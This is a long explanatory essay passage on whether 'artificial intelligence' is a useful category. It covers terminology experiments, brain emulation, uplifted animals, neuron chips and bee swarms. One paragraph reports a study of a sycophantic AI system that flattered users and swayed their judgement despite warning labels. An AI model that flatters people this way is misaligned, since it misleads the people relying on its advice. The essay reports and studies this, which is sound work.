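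If one model does ten jobs, dividing systems by job separates ones that share many faults. A weakness from poisoned training data, for example, may appear in all ten. "Language model" is then a more useful category than it would be if each job had its own program. Luccioni and LaCroix think the public and the markets now mostly mean language models when they say "AI". People who use the term this way will then generalise more successfully than Wood and colleagues fear, though they will still be wrong about the missile and the hospital scanner.

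Wood and colleagues also admit that a system with no language model at its core may contain one for some other function. A single noun isn't much help in describing such a system. Georgetown's policy of describing the technology works better. A reader who sees "The ministry uses a commercial language model to summarise complaints, and a clerk decides each case" can tell which findings might apply and whom to hold responsible. But this takes a whole sentence, and people who write headlines and the titles of laws need something shorter.

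## Experiments on how the term changes people's judgement

Describing a system properly takes a whole sentence, so it would help to know how the extra words affect readers. The critics assume that the shared word misleads people. Researchers can test this by giving different people different descriptions of the same system, and several teams have done so since 2020.

The experiments changed different parts of the text. Some replaced the noun "AI" with "algorithm". Others changed the verbs, so that an app "stores" its user's habits instead of "remembering" them. Others changed the content, for instance by adding that a chatbot flatters its users. Only changing the noun tests the term "artificial intelligence" itself. An experiment on verbs can leave "AI" in both versions of a text, and one on content gives readers new information, which ought to change their minds.

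### Swapping the noun

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions, ranging from "computer program" to "robot". Each participant saw only one term. In the first study, 397 people rated the system their term referred to on six properties, including complexity. In the second, 622 people read short stories about automated decisions. The stories came from an earlier study of fairness, and only the term varied between participants.

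The term affected how complex people thought the system was, and "artificial intelligence" suggested more complexity than any of the other nine terms. It also affected how much people trusted the system in the stories. It made no clear difference to how well they thought the system could do particular tasks, or to whether they considered the procedure fair. The result for tasks doesn't support one of Tucker's reasons for giving up the term, which was that the public might assume "AI" is more capable than it is. But only about forty of the 397 people read each term, so the first study could easily have missed a small difference.

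It is also hard to tell whether the word misled anyone, because the participants weren't judging a real system whose complexity they could get wrong. Someone who hears that a company uses AI has some reason to expect something more complex than a payroll program, since people seldom call payroll programs AI.

The effect could still lead studies to conflicting results. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, point to two earlier studies of software that screens job applicants. In one, researchers called the software an "algorithm" and people preferred a human manager, while in the other, researchers called it "AI" and people preferred the software. Candrian and Scherer suspect that the terms explain much of the disagreement, though separate studies also differ in other ways.

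Langer and colleagues finished their work about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their participants probably associated "AI" with films and news stories, whereas participants today may think of a chatbot they use to write emails. Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-term comparison since.

The nearest thing is an experiment by Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, which mainly compares "algorithm" with "chatbot". In a first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer when predicting share prices and when judging romantic attraction. In a second, 568 people received advice under one of several names, and the team measured how much of it they took. The measure, called the weight of advice, is usually

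weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so that 0 means a person ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely, for share prices and romance alike. This is better evidence than a rating of trust, because it records what people did. However, the two words aren't synonyms. A chatbot is a program for conversation, and a person who wants a share price forecast may sensibly expect less from it.

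Candrian and Scherer's own experiments have a similar problem. In three studies, people were more forgiving of a system's mistake when the system was described as "AI" than when it was described as "algorithmic". Candrian and Scherer argue that people expect a program with fixed rules to repeat its mistake, but expect AI to improve. However, the descriptions apparently differed in more than the noun, since the "AI" was self-learning and the "algorithmic" system followed rules. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) suggests that the learning matters more than the name. In five studies with 1,167 people, participants used algorithms more when they were labelled as "learning", although both groups read the word "algorithm".

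If the term "AI" makes people expect a system to learn from its mistakes, they will often be wrong. Some spam filters adjust when a user marks a message as junk, but a language model normally doesn't change until its developer retrains it, however often users correct it. A writer can keep the word "AI" and prevent the misunderstanding by saying whether the system learns while in use.

### Changing the verbs

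Tucker's essay also prompted an experiment on *anthropomorphic* language, which attributes human abilities to things that aren't human. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as an app that recommends restaurants and an app that recommends shares. They described each product in both human and plain terms. For example, the restaurant app either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Each participant saw one product of a pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, assigned at random. They then chose the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give its users better results.

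Overall, the wording made almost no difference. Across two studies with 954 people, participants chose the product described in human terms in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions (51%) about which product they themselves would trust. The share was also 51% when the question was about better results. One of the researchers was Bender, a prominent critic of the way companies sell AI, so the team was probably not hoping for this result.

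Some of the preferences for particular products may be due to chance. People tended to prefer human terms for the recommendation apps and two personal assistants, and plain terms for a pair of military drones. With eight pairs, two questions and two studies, there were 32 comparisons. Five were significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two, and only the preference about personal assistants was significant in both studies. The results by age look even more like chance. The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human terms, while the 37 who were older strongly preferred plain ones.

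Inie and colleagues changed technical terms as well as verbs. They described an email assistant called Cameron as running on "artificial intelligence" in one version and "automatic pattern matching" in the other. One participant who chose the pattern-matching version wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal program because they thought that, unlike its rival, it didn't use neural networks. It did, but the team had renamed them "weighted networks". These are only a few comments, but they contain the clearest false beliefs in any of these experiments, which came from descriptions that avoided the familiar terms.

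The design also forced people to choose between two products. Many distrusted both and picked the one that could do less damage, so the experiment can't show whether human terms raise or lower trust in general. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by measuring people's attitudes before and after reading. They recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of adapted news articles and explainers. Two groups read about large language models and two about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. For each technology, one group's text used human terms and the other's did not. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

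For each attitude, the effect of the wording is

effect = (after − before, human terms) − (after − before, plain terms)

so anything that both groups have in common, such as getting tired of surveys, cancels out. There were 13 measures, covering who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

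Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that the wording has no effect. When the team combined language models and recommendation systems, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the last was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, whether AI will match human teachers, showed weak signs of an effect. For recommendation systems alone, ten favoured no effect and three were inconclusive.

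The results on blame are the most relevant to Luccioni and LaCroix's argument that talk of autonomous AI hides the people responsible. The plain text about recommendation systems roughly followed the Georgetown rule. In it, companies use algorithms to influence what people buy, whereas in the other version "smart engines" strongly influence their purchases. People who read the plain text still held developers no more responsible for harm, and the AI no less responsible, than readers of the other version did. But a single reading session is limited exposure. Most participants had presumably read for years about machines that think and decide, and a few pages of careful prose may not undo that. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small for them to detect could matter if it reached millions of readers.

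The plain text may also be harder to understand. Of the 200 people who read the plain text about language models, 38 failed the reading test, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the same material in human terms. The difference could be due to chance, and there was no such gap for recommendation systems.

The experiment is a weak test of how the word "AI" affects people's judgement, because both versions of the text about language models refer to "today's AI boom" and the survey asked everyone about "AI systems".

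### Changing the content

The 97 people in the fifth group, who read about catastrophic risks, did become more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a factor of about 37, but this result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. Oddly, the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, although the articles were about dangers of this magnitude. Readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the factor they give is only 2.67, lower than another they call weak.

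The contrast between naming a system and giving information about it also appears with short labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with a *sycophantic* AI system, one that tells people what they want to hear. A label that only identified it as AI made no significant difference to what people thought of it, possibly because they already realised they were dealing with AI. Labels that warned of the flattery or its effects lowered people's trust and made them less inclined to return, but only by a small amount (between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings also did little to stop the system's advice from swaying people.

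The word "AI" has more effect when it tells people something they didn't know. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labeling headlines this way made people rate them as less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether a person or a program had written them. Ratings fell by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labeling a headline false. According to the paper, this happened because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper could correct that assumption by saying what the journalist did, but not by changing "AI" to "language model".

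### What about experts?

Wood and colleagues address their appeal to specialists, but nearly all these experiments tested the general public. The closest to a test on specialists is *What's in a name?* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 93 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff in the American Midwest. Their workplaces were trying out software that predicts which patients are at risk. About half were asked about "artificial intelligence" and the rest were asked the same questions about "augmented human intelligence", a name meant to suggest that computers support people rather than replace them. On a five-point scale, the average answers differed by at most 0.22 points, and no difference was significant. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. The staff were also experts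 in medicine, not AI, and the questions dealt with their hopes and worries about their jobs.

The term may also influence investors. Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that companies known as AI companies raise 15% to 50% more in each funding round than other technology startups. But the comparison did not control for product, so differences other than the name may explain the extra funding.

None of these results show that experts reason worse when they use the word "AI", because the experiments measured trust, preference and opinion. The overgeneralising that Rystrøm and colleagues found in research papers is a mistake of inference, which people can make without trusting AI any more or less.

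Some critics also favor plain wording for a reason that doesn't depend on readers' attitudes. According to Glessmer (2026), Inie and two colleagues, including Bender, still recommend it for scientific papers because better terms make a paper's claims clearer and more realistic. An experiment on readers can't settle this, because it is a claim about what writers do when they have to be specific.

Researchers could test experts' inferences directly. They could tell officials that a program for screening CVs had picked up a bias from its training data, calling it "an AI system" for half of them and "a machine-learning classifier" for the rest. They could then ask both groups whether a benefits checker with handwritten rules might have the same fault. The correct answer is no, because the checker has no training data. If more officials in the first group got this wrong, the difference would be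 due to the term.

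## Uploads, uplifted animals and part-biological machines

A program that screens CVs and a program that checks benefit claims work differently, but engineers wrote or trained both. The complaint that "artificial intelligence" covers too little mostly concerns minds that nobody would build from scratch. An *upload* is a mind copied from a particular brain and run on a computer. An *uplifted animal* is one that people have made more intelligent, and it would still think with living brain cells. Other cases are machines that compute with living neurons and people with machines in their heads. Nobody has made an upload or given an animal anything like human intelligence, but a company in Melbourne already sells a computer that contains human neurons.

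### Copying a brain

Researchers call the proposed method *whole brain emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, while an *emulation* does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory in the copied brain, or report that there was none.

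The distinction matters because only an emulation lets people apply findings about the original to the copy in new situations. The standard for an uploaded fly in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026, is that a neuroscientist should be able to run an experiment on the copy and trust that a living fly would give the same result.

Researchers would first record the activity of the animal's neurons while it was alive, because they can't tell from the wiring alone how strongly or quickly each one responds. After the animal died, they would preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. AI programs would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct the mistakes. The result would be a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they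 pass signals to one another.

A modeller then has to choose equations for the neurons. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a cell as a container that fills with electric charge and slowly leaks it:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, τ measures how slowly charge leaks away, and I(t) is the input from other neurons, expressed as a voltage. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to and resets. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments or track its ion channels, the pores that let charge through. Finally, the modeller runs all the neurons together, connects them to a real or virtual body, and compares the behaviour with the original's.

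### How far the maps have got

The largest complete map of neurons and their connections is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and researchers published it in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026). For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues could report only small samples.

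| Animal | Approximate number of neurons | Most complete synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Fruit fly | 167,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |

Even the human sample is mostly uncorrected. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and by 2025 people had fully checked 104 of them.

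Money is a large part of the problem, although costs have fallen quickly. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) forecasts that the cost per neuron will approach $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map below $100 billion.

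Human checking used to account for most of the cost of mapping a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a whole mouse brain would require $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have brought the cost of checking down to roughly that of imaging. Storage needs are harder to reduce. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, before compression. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites researchers who expect the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years.

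A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to emulate it. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring since 1986, and modellers have reproduced some of its behaviour, but the McGovern Institute quotes Davy Deng, who works on emulating the worm, as saying that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". Electron microscopes reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses or how strong it is. Recording living brains would help, but the best attempts so far have captured only about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons at once. Physical limits may rule out whole-brain recordings at this resolution in mammals, so researchers would have to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

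Nobody knows how accurate a copy has to be. In the new fly map, fewer than 5% of neurons in the male brain are found only in males or take a different form in females, and 12% differ in their wiring. Yet males and females respond to the same stimulus with quite different behaviour. Errors of that size, if they fell in the wrong places, could presumably make a copy of one fly behave like another.

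### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the startup Eon Systems, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating while dots representing its neurons flickered alongside. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, to an existing model of its body, with 87 joints.

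When virtual dust lands on the antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few *descending neurons*, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "groom" or "turn left". The commands go to controllers that researchers had already trained to imitate flies. The resulting movement changes what the virtual fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

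So the brain model chooses among a handful of behaviours and the controllers carry them out. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord coordinate its legs. Eon's fly has no nerve cord and largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there's sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. Supporters of brain emulation also objected, including Carboncopies in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

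Andregg replied that uploading has different levels. He is right that fidelity comes in degrees, so "upload" is vague in the same way as "bald". But Eon's fly falls well short of even a borderline case. If it counts as a partial upload, so does every earlier brain model that used real wiring, and people can no longer use the word to predict what an upload will do. Eon's fly would not court, learn or recover from an injury, so knowing how living flies do these things doesn't help anyone predict its behavior.

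Readers of the essay disagreed about whether cruder copies of a brain might eventually be good enough. One thought they might, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to cope with noise. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a chemical signal affects the whole brain in the same direction. A tiny dose of LSD can drastically change a person's thinking, which suggests that missing chemical signals are the more serious danger.

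A newer project is even further from uploading, although the name "digital twin" may mislead people into expecting a copy of a particular person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields too coarsely to show individual neurons, and the model would learn patterns from many people. If the project succeeds, it will produce a simulation of human brain activity, which the term "artificial intelligence" will describe well.

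### Is an upload human?

Suppose researchers one day copy the brain of a retired teacher called Ana into a computer program. The term "artificial intelligence" seems to fit the copy because people made the program, but nobody designed its intelligence, which came from Ana's genes, her parents and forty years of teaching.

A faithful copy of Ana would remember her pupils and lose its temper at the same things she does. Findings about human memory should apply to it, because it has the same memory circuits. Findings about human bodies might not, though the line between the two is hard to draw. A map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits throughout the body share control of behaviour with the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a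 neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, objects to the idea that a person could live on as thoughts in a computer: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." A faithful copy of Ana might therefore need an accurate simulation of her stomach and glands.

The copy is human in character but not in biology, since it has no cells. Whether that is enough to call it human depends on what someone wants to know. Someone predicting whether the copy would take a bribe should ask what Ana would do, and knowing about language models would hardly help. Someone predicting how many copies could be at work by Friday should think about software instead. Philosophers also ask whether the copy is conscious, and whether it is Ana or only somebody just like her, but the answers wouldn't change either prediction.

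If the copy ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience a day in 86 seconds and a year in under nine hours. If Ana's daughter took ten seconds to answer a question, the copy would wait for nearly three hours. Each thought would still be as human as before, because the same steps would happen in the same order. But knowledge about human lives would fairly soon stop applying to the copy. After about eight weeks, it would have lived for 150 years, longer than any human being, and spent much of that time alone or with other copies. Nobody knows whether a human personality would stay stable for that long.

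Running a brain on a computer doesn't guarantee such speed, either. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulating a mammal's brain even in real time, with simplified neurons, strains the memory of today's computers and the links between their processors. An early upload might think more slowly than the person it came from.

A copy edited for obedience is the hardest to call human. To make the edit directly, its makers would have to know which connections make Ana stubborn, which takes more understanding than copying them. They might instead make thousands of slightly altered copies and keep the ones that follow orders, or repeatedly reward one copy for obedience. Either method would be a kind of training, like that used to shape language models. The result might still have Ana's memories, accent and sense of humour. But people could no longer predict from Ana's behaviour what the copy would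 do if ordered to hurt a child, and that may be the only thing about it that anyone urgently needs to know. Some researchers hope that AI with a human-like architecture would be easier to align with human values, but an edit like this could remove the resemblance they rely on.

The category "upload" therefore supports inferences about its members only as far as the copying is faithful. Some writers use "digital mind" for both uploads and conscious AI. That term identifies the substrate but doesn't indicate whether the mind was modeled on a human being.

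### Uplifted animals

The idea of uplifted animals comes from fiction. In H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a surgeon carves animals into rough imitations of people, and they recite a law that forbids them to behave like beasts. Olaf Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944) is about a sheepdog with human intelligence. In *What is "Uplift?"*, Dvorsky (2009) treats both novels as forerunners. David Brin's novels popularized the word "uplift" in the 1980s. In them, older alien species keep the animals they uplift in servitude for a hundred thousand years, while humans give their dolphins and chimpanzees nearly equal rights.

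George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist, thinks people should try to uplift animals. In *All Together Now*, Dvorsky (2006) expects that methods for enhancing human minds will also work on other animals, and he wants to give animals the mental and social skills to govern themselves and take part in politics. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Should we create animals with human-like intelligence* quotes, he calls it "unethical, negligent, and even hypocritical" for humans to enhance only themselves. James Hughes, another supporter, asks in Vice's *If we can make animals smarter, should we* whether humans have a duty to help neighbouring species out of their dependence on us.

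In 2009, the bioethicist Sarah Chan reached a more careful conclusion: if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, then enhancing animals can be one too. Someone who doubts that enhancing humans can be an obligation can accept this argument without accepting a duty to enhance dolphins. It also matters whom a change benefits, since making a cow give more milk helps the farmer but may well leave the cow worse off. Dvorsky accepts this point and wants laws against changes that would deliberately limit an animal's mind or body, which would rule out the animal equivalent of the obedient Ana.

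The case for uplift is weakest on whether intelligence would be good for the animal. Dvorsky's charge of hypocrisy depends on the assumption that it would. A dolphin can't consent to uplift, just as a child can't consent to being sent to school, but the child grows up among others like it, whereas the first uplifted dolphin would have nobody of its own kind to talk to. The philosopher Thomas Baldwin wanted scientists to stop well short of this. Under his proposed "Great Ape Test", quoted in the blog post *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris*, they should "hold off" if modified monkeys start to acquire abilities like those of chimpanzees.

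### What experiments on animals have changed

Nobody knows how to uplift an animal, but biologists have the tools to attempt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* describes the standard procedure for altering genes in mice. Scientists alter the DNA of stem cells from one embryo, insert the cells into another early embryo, and implant that embryo in a surrogate mother. The pup is a *chimera*, a mixture of two sets of cells. If its eggs or sperm come from the altered cells, its descendants can carry the change in every cell. An uplifter would have to repeat something like this for a great many genes, most of them unknown, and then raise and teach the animal.

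Actual experiments have changed one gene at a time. In 2009 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a protein people need for normal speech. It differs from the mouse version at three places, and two of those changes arose in the human line. The mice's pups made slightly different calls, and some of the mice's neurons grew longer branches. In 2014 Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues reported that such mice learned a maze faster than other mice when they could solve it either by landmarks or by habit, but did no better when the task allowed only one of these methods.

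Work on monkeys comes closer to Baldwin's red light. In 2019 a team under Bing Su in Kunming described macaques with extra, human copies of *MCPH1*, a gene involved in brain growth. Six of the eleven monkeys died, and the team tested the other five. Their brains were no larger than usual but matured more slowly, as human brains do. The monkeys also did better on a test of short-term memory, though five animals are too few for much confidence in that result. In 2020 researchers in Germany and Japan gave marmoset fetuses a gene that only humans have, *ARHGAP11B*, and the outer layer of their brains grew larger and began to fold. The team ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

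Other scientists have transplanted human cells into animals. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues in Rochester, New York, put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. The cells spread widely, and the adult mice learned several tasks faster than mice with transplanted mouse cells. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford implanted clumps of human brain tissue in newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill up to a third of one side of the brain. Its neurons responded when the scientists moved the rats' whiskers, and the scientists could teach the rats to lick for water by stimulating the neurons with light. Yet the rats did no better on memory tests than ordinary rats. Apparently, even a large piece of human brain tissue doesn't necessarily make an animal's abilities more human.

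None of these animals is uplifted in Brin's sense. The experiments produced small changes in a few measurements, and getting better at a maze is far from being able to talk. If somebody went much further, the phrase "artificial intelligence" wouldn't fit the result. The animal's extra intelligence would be artificial in the sense that people had caused it on purpose, but there would be no machine. Nobody could copy the animal, speed it up or inspect its memory, and it would take years to grow up. An expert on macaques could predict a good deal about an uplifted macaque's appetites, fears and friendships, but a software engineer would have no advantage over anybody else.

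### Neurons on chips and people with implants

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a chip covered with electrodes, had learned to play the video game *Pong*. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle. After a hit, the cells got a brief, predictable signal, and after a miss they got several seconds of random stimulation. Rallies grew longer within five minutes, but cells that got no feedback did not improve.

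The team proposed that neurons act to make their surroundings more predictable, and called the cells sentient, a word many neuroscientists objected to. The cells never became good at *Pong*, and a few lines of code would beat them, but they changed their behaviour in response to its consequences. In 2025 the company began selling a computer, the CL1, that keeps human neurons alive for months so that customers can program them.

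A *brain organoid* is a small clump of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The cells form layers somewhat like those of a developing brain, but without a blood supply the clump stays about the size of a pea. In 2023, Feng Guo's group at Indiana University connected an organoid to a computer. The group turned recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, sent them to the organoid, and had an ordinary program guess the speaker from the organoid's response. The program's accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days. When the team used a drug that stops neurons from changing their connections, the improvement disappeared, which suggests that some of the learning took place in the tissue.

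The term "artificial intelligence" only partly fits part-biological machines such as the CL1, which belong to a large family of hybrids that Ricard Solé and colleagues have tried to map. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase "made, not grown" doesn't help to classify the CL1, because its neurons are both made and grown. Engineers can copy nearly every other AI system perfectly in minutes, but each culture of neurons is unique and eventually dies. The best-supported generalisation about AI, that it can be copied, therefore doesn't apply to the CL1.

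People with implants are partly artificial, though they are clearly still human. Hundreds of thousands of people have a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses on the nerve of the ear. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put more than a thousand electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man, who could then move a cursor by thinking about it. A familiar thought experiment extends this to the whole brain. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with tiny chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She talks and behaves as before throughout, even after all 86 billion neurons have been replaced.

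No single operation in this series turns a human into something else, so "human" is vague, just as "AI" is vague across the range from logistic regression to language models. The vagueness matters less than it seems to, because people use "human" for several purposes. If the word refers to descent, she stays human throughout, because surgery doesn't change her ancestry. If it refers to living human tissue, her brain stops being human somewhere in the middle of the series. If it refers to a way of thinking and feeling, she stops being human only when what is known about other people no longer helps to predict her. Chips that behave exactly like neurons would never bring her to that point, but a single implant that removed all fear might bring her much closer.

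### Three senses of "artificial"

At the end of the operations, the woman's brain might be physically identical to the computer that runs a faithful upload, even though she would be a patient and the computer a product. Part of the confusion comes from the word "artificial", which can refer to origin, material or design. An artificial lake is artificial in origin because people made it on purpose, but its water is ordinary. Artificial leather is artificial in material because it isn't leather. An artificial language such as Esperanto is artificial in design because somebody worked out its grammar, though people speak it with their natural voices.

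| | Did people bring it about on purpose? (origin) | Is it made of something other than living tissue? (material) | Did people determine how it thinks? (design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Largely, through training |
| Faithful upload | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upload edited for obedience | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Uplifted macaque | Its extra intelligence, yes | No | In small part |
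| Neurons on a chip | Yes | In part | In part |
| Person with an implant | No | In part | Hardly at all |

Each sense of "artificial" supports different predictions. A mind's material is most relevant to whether someone could copy it, pause it or run it faster. Its design is a better guide to what it is likely to want, and its origin helps identify who should be held responsible for it. McCarthy and his colleagues had little reason to separate the three senses when they chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, because the machines they hoped for would have been artificial in all of them. The same is true of nearly everything engineers now call AI, so the word seldom misleads them about their own work, but it does mislead people who reason from one sense to another, for instance by assuming that a mind on a computer must have a machine's motives.

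## Hive minds, organisations and self-replicating machines

An uplifted macaque or a faithful copy of Ana would be one mind, if it was a mind at all. Counting the minds in a beehive or a corporation is harder, and a self-replicating machine, which builds working copies of itself, may have none. "Artificial intelligence" fits most of these badly, and so does "mind", because people who use that word usually assume they can tell where one mind ends and the next begins.

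The science-fiction writer Edmond Hamilton used the phrase "hive mind" in 1942 in a comparison with bees, and people now apply it to at least three different things. The first is a set of brains so closely linked that thoughts pass between them, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. Such brains might really be one mind, but nobody has made any. The second is an insect colony, whose members exchange simple signals but, as far as anyone knows, no thoughts. Biologists have studied in great detail how these colonies make decisions. The third is a group that merely coordinates, such as an online forum where everybody seems to hold the same opinion. The forum's users remain separate people who read each other's messages, so they are a hive mind only as a figure of speech. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have proposed finer divisions.

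### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony splits. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees cluster on a branch while a few hundred of them, the scouts, look for a new home. They prefer a hollow high in a tree, with at least 20 litres of space and a small, south-facing entrance. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes ten years of research on how the scouts choose.

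A scout that finds a suitable hollow returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back, and repeats this many times. The angle and length of the run indicate the site's direction and distance. Her first dance for an excellent site may contain 100 circuits or more, while a mediocre site gets a weaker dance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it too, so better sites gain supporters faster.

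Scouts also interrupt dances for rival sites by butting their heads against the dancer and giving a short buzz, called the *stop signal*. One signal has little effect, but a dancer that receives several soon stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

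A standard model shows why this helps. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives it in this form, where xᵢ is the share of scouts committed to site i and u is the share that are uncommitted:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢu − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢuxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

The four terms stand for scouts that discover the site by themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts that dancers recruit, and scouts that give up because supporters of other sites have sent them stop signals. Suppose there are two equally good sites, and let D be the lead of one over the other. Subtracting one site's equation from the other's leaves

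dD/dt = (ρu − α)D

so a small lead grows only if ρu is greater than α, which means that enough scouts are still uncommitted. Without stop signals, the two camps absorb scouts until ρu falls below α. Any lead then shrinks to nothing, and the swarm is stuck. Stop signals cancel out of the equation for D, but they send scouts from both camps back to the uncommitted pool, which raises u. If the signals are strong enough, a chance lead of a few bees keeps growing until one site wins.

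The swarm starts to prepare for flight once about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, even if the scouts don't all agree yet. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this on an island off Maine with almost no trees, where the bees had to use the boxes provided. When the team put five identical boxes side by side, the scouts spread out and took longer to reach 15 at any one box. The swarms took off after 442 minutes on average, compared with 196 when there was only one box. Scouts that sense this quorum go back and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to shiver until their flight muscles reach about 35°C.

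Swarms usually choose well. The team offered several swarms four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40 litres. Scouts never found the large box first, yet nearly every swarm chose it.

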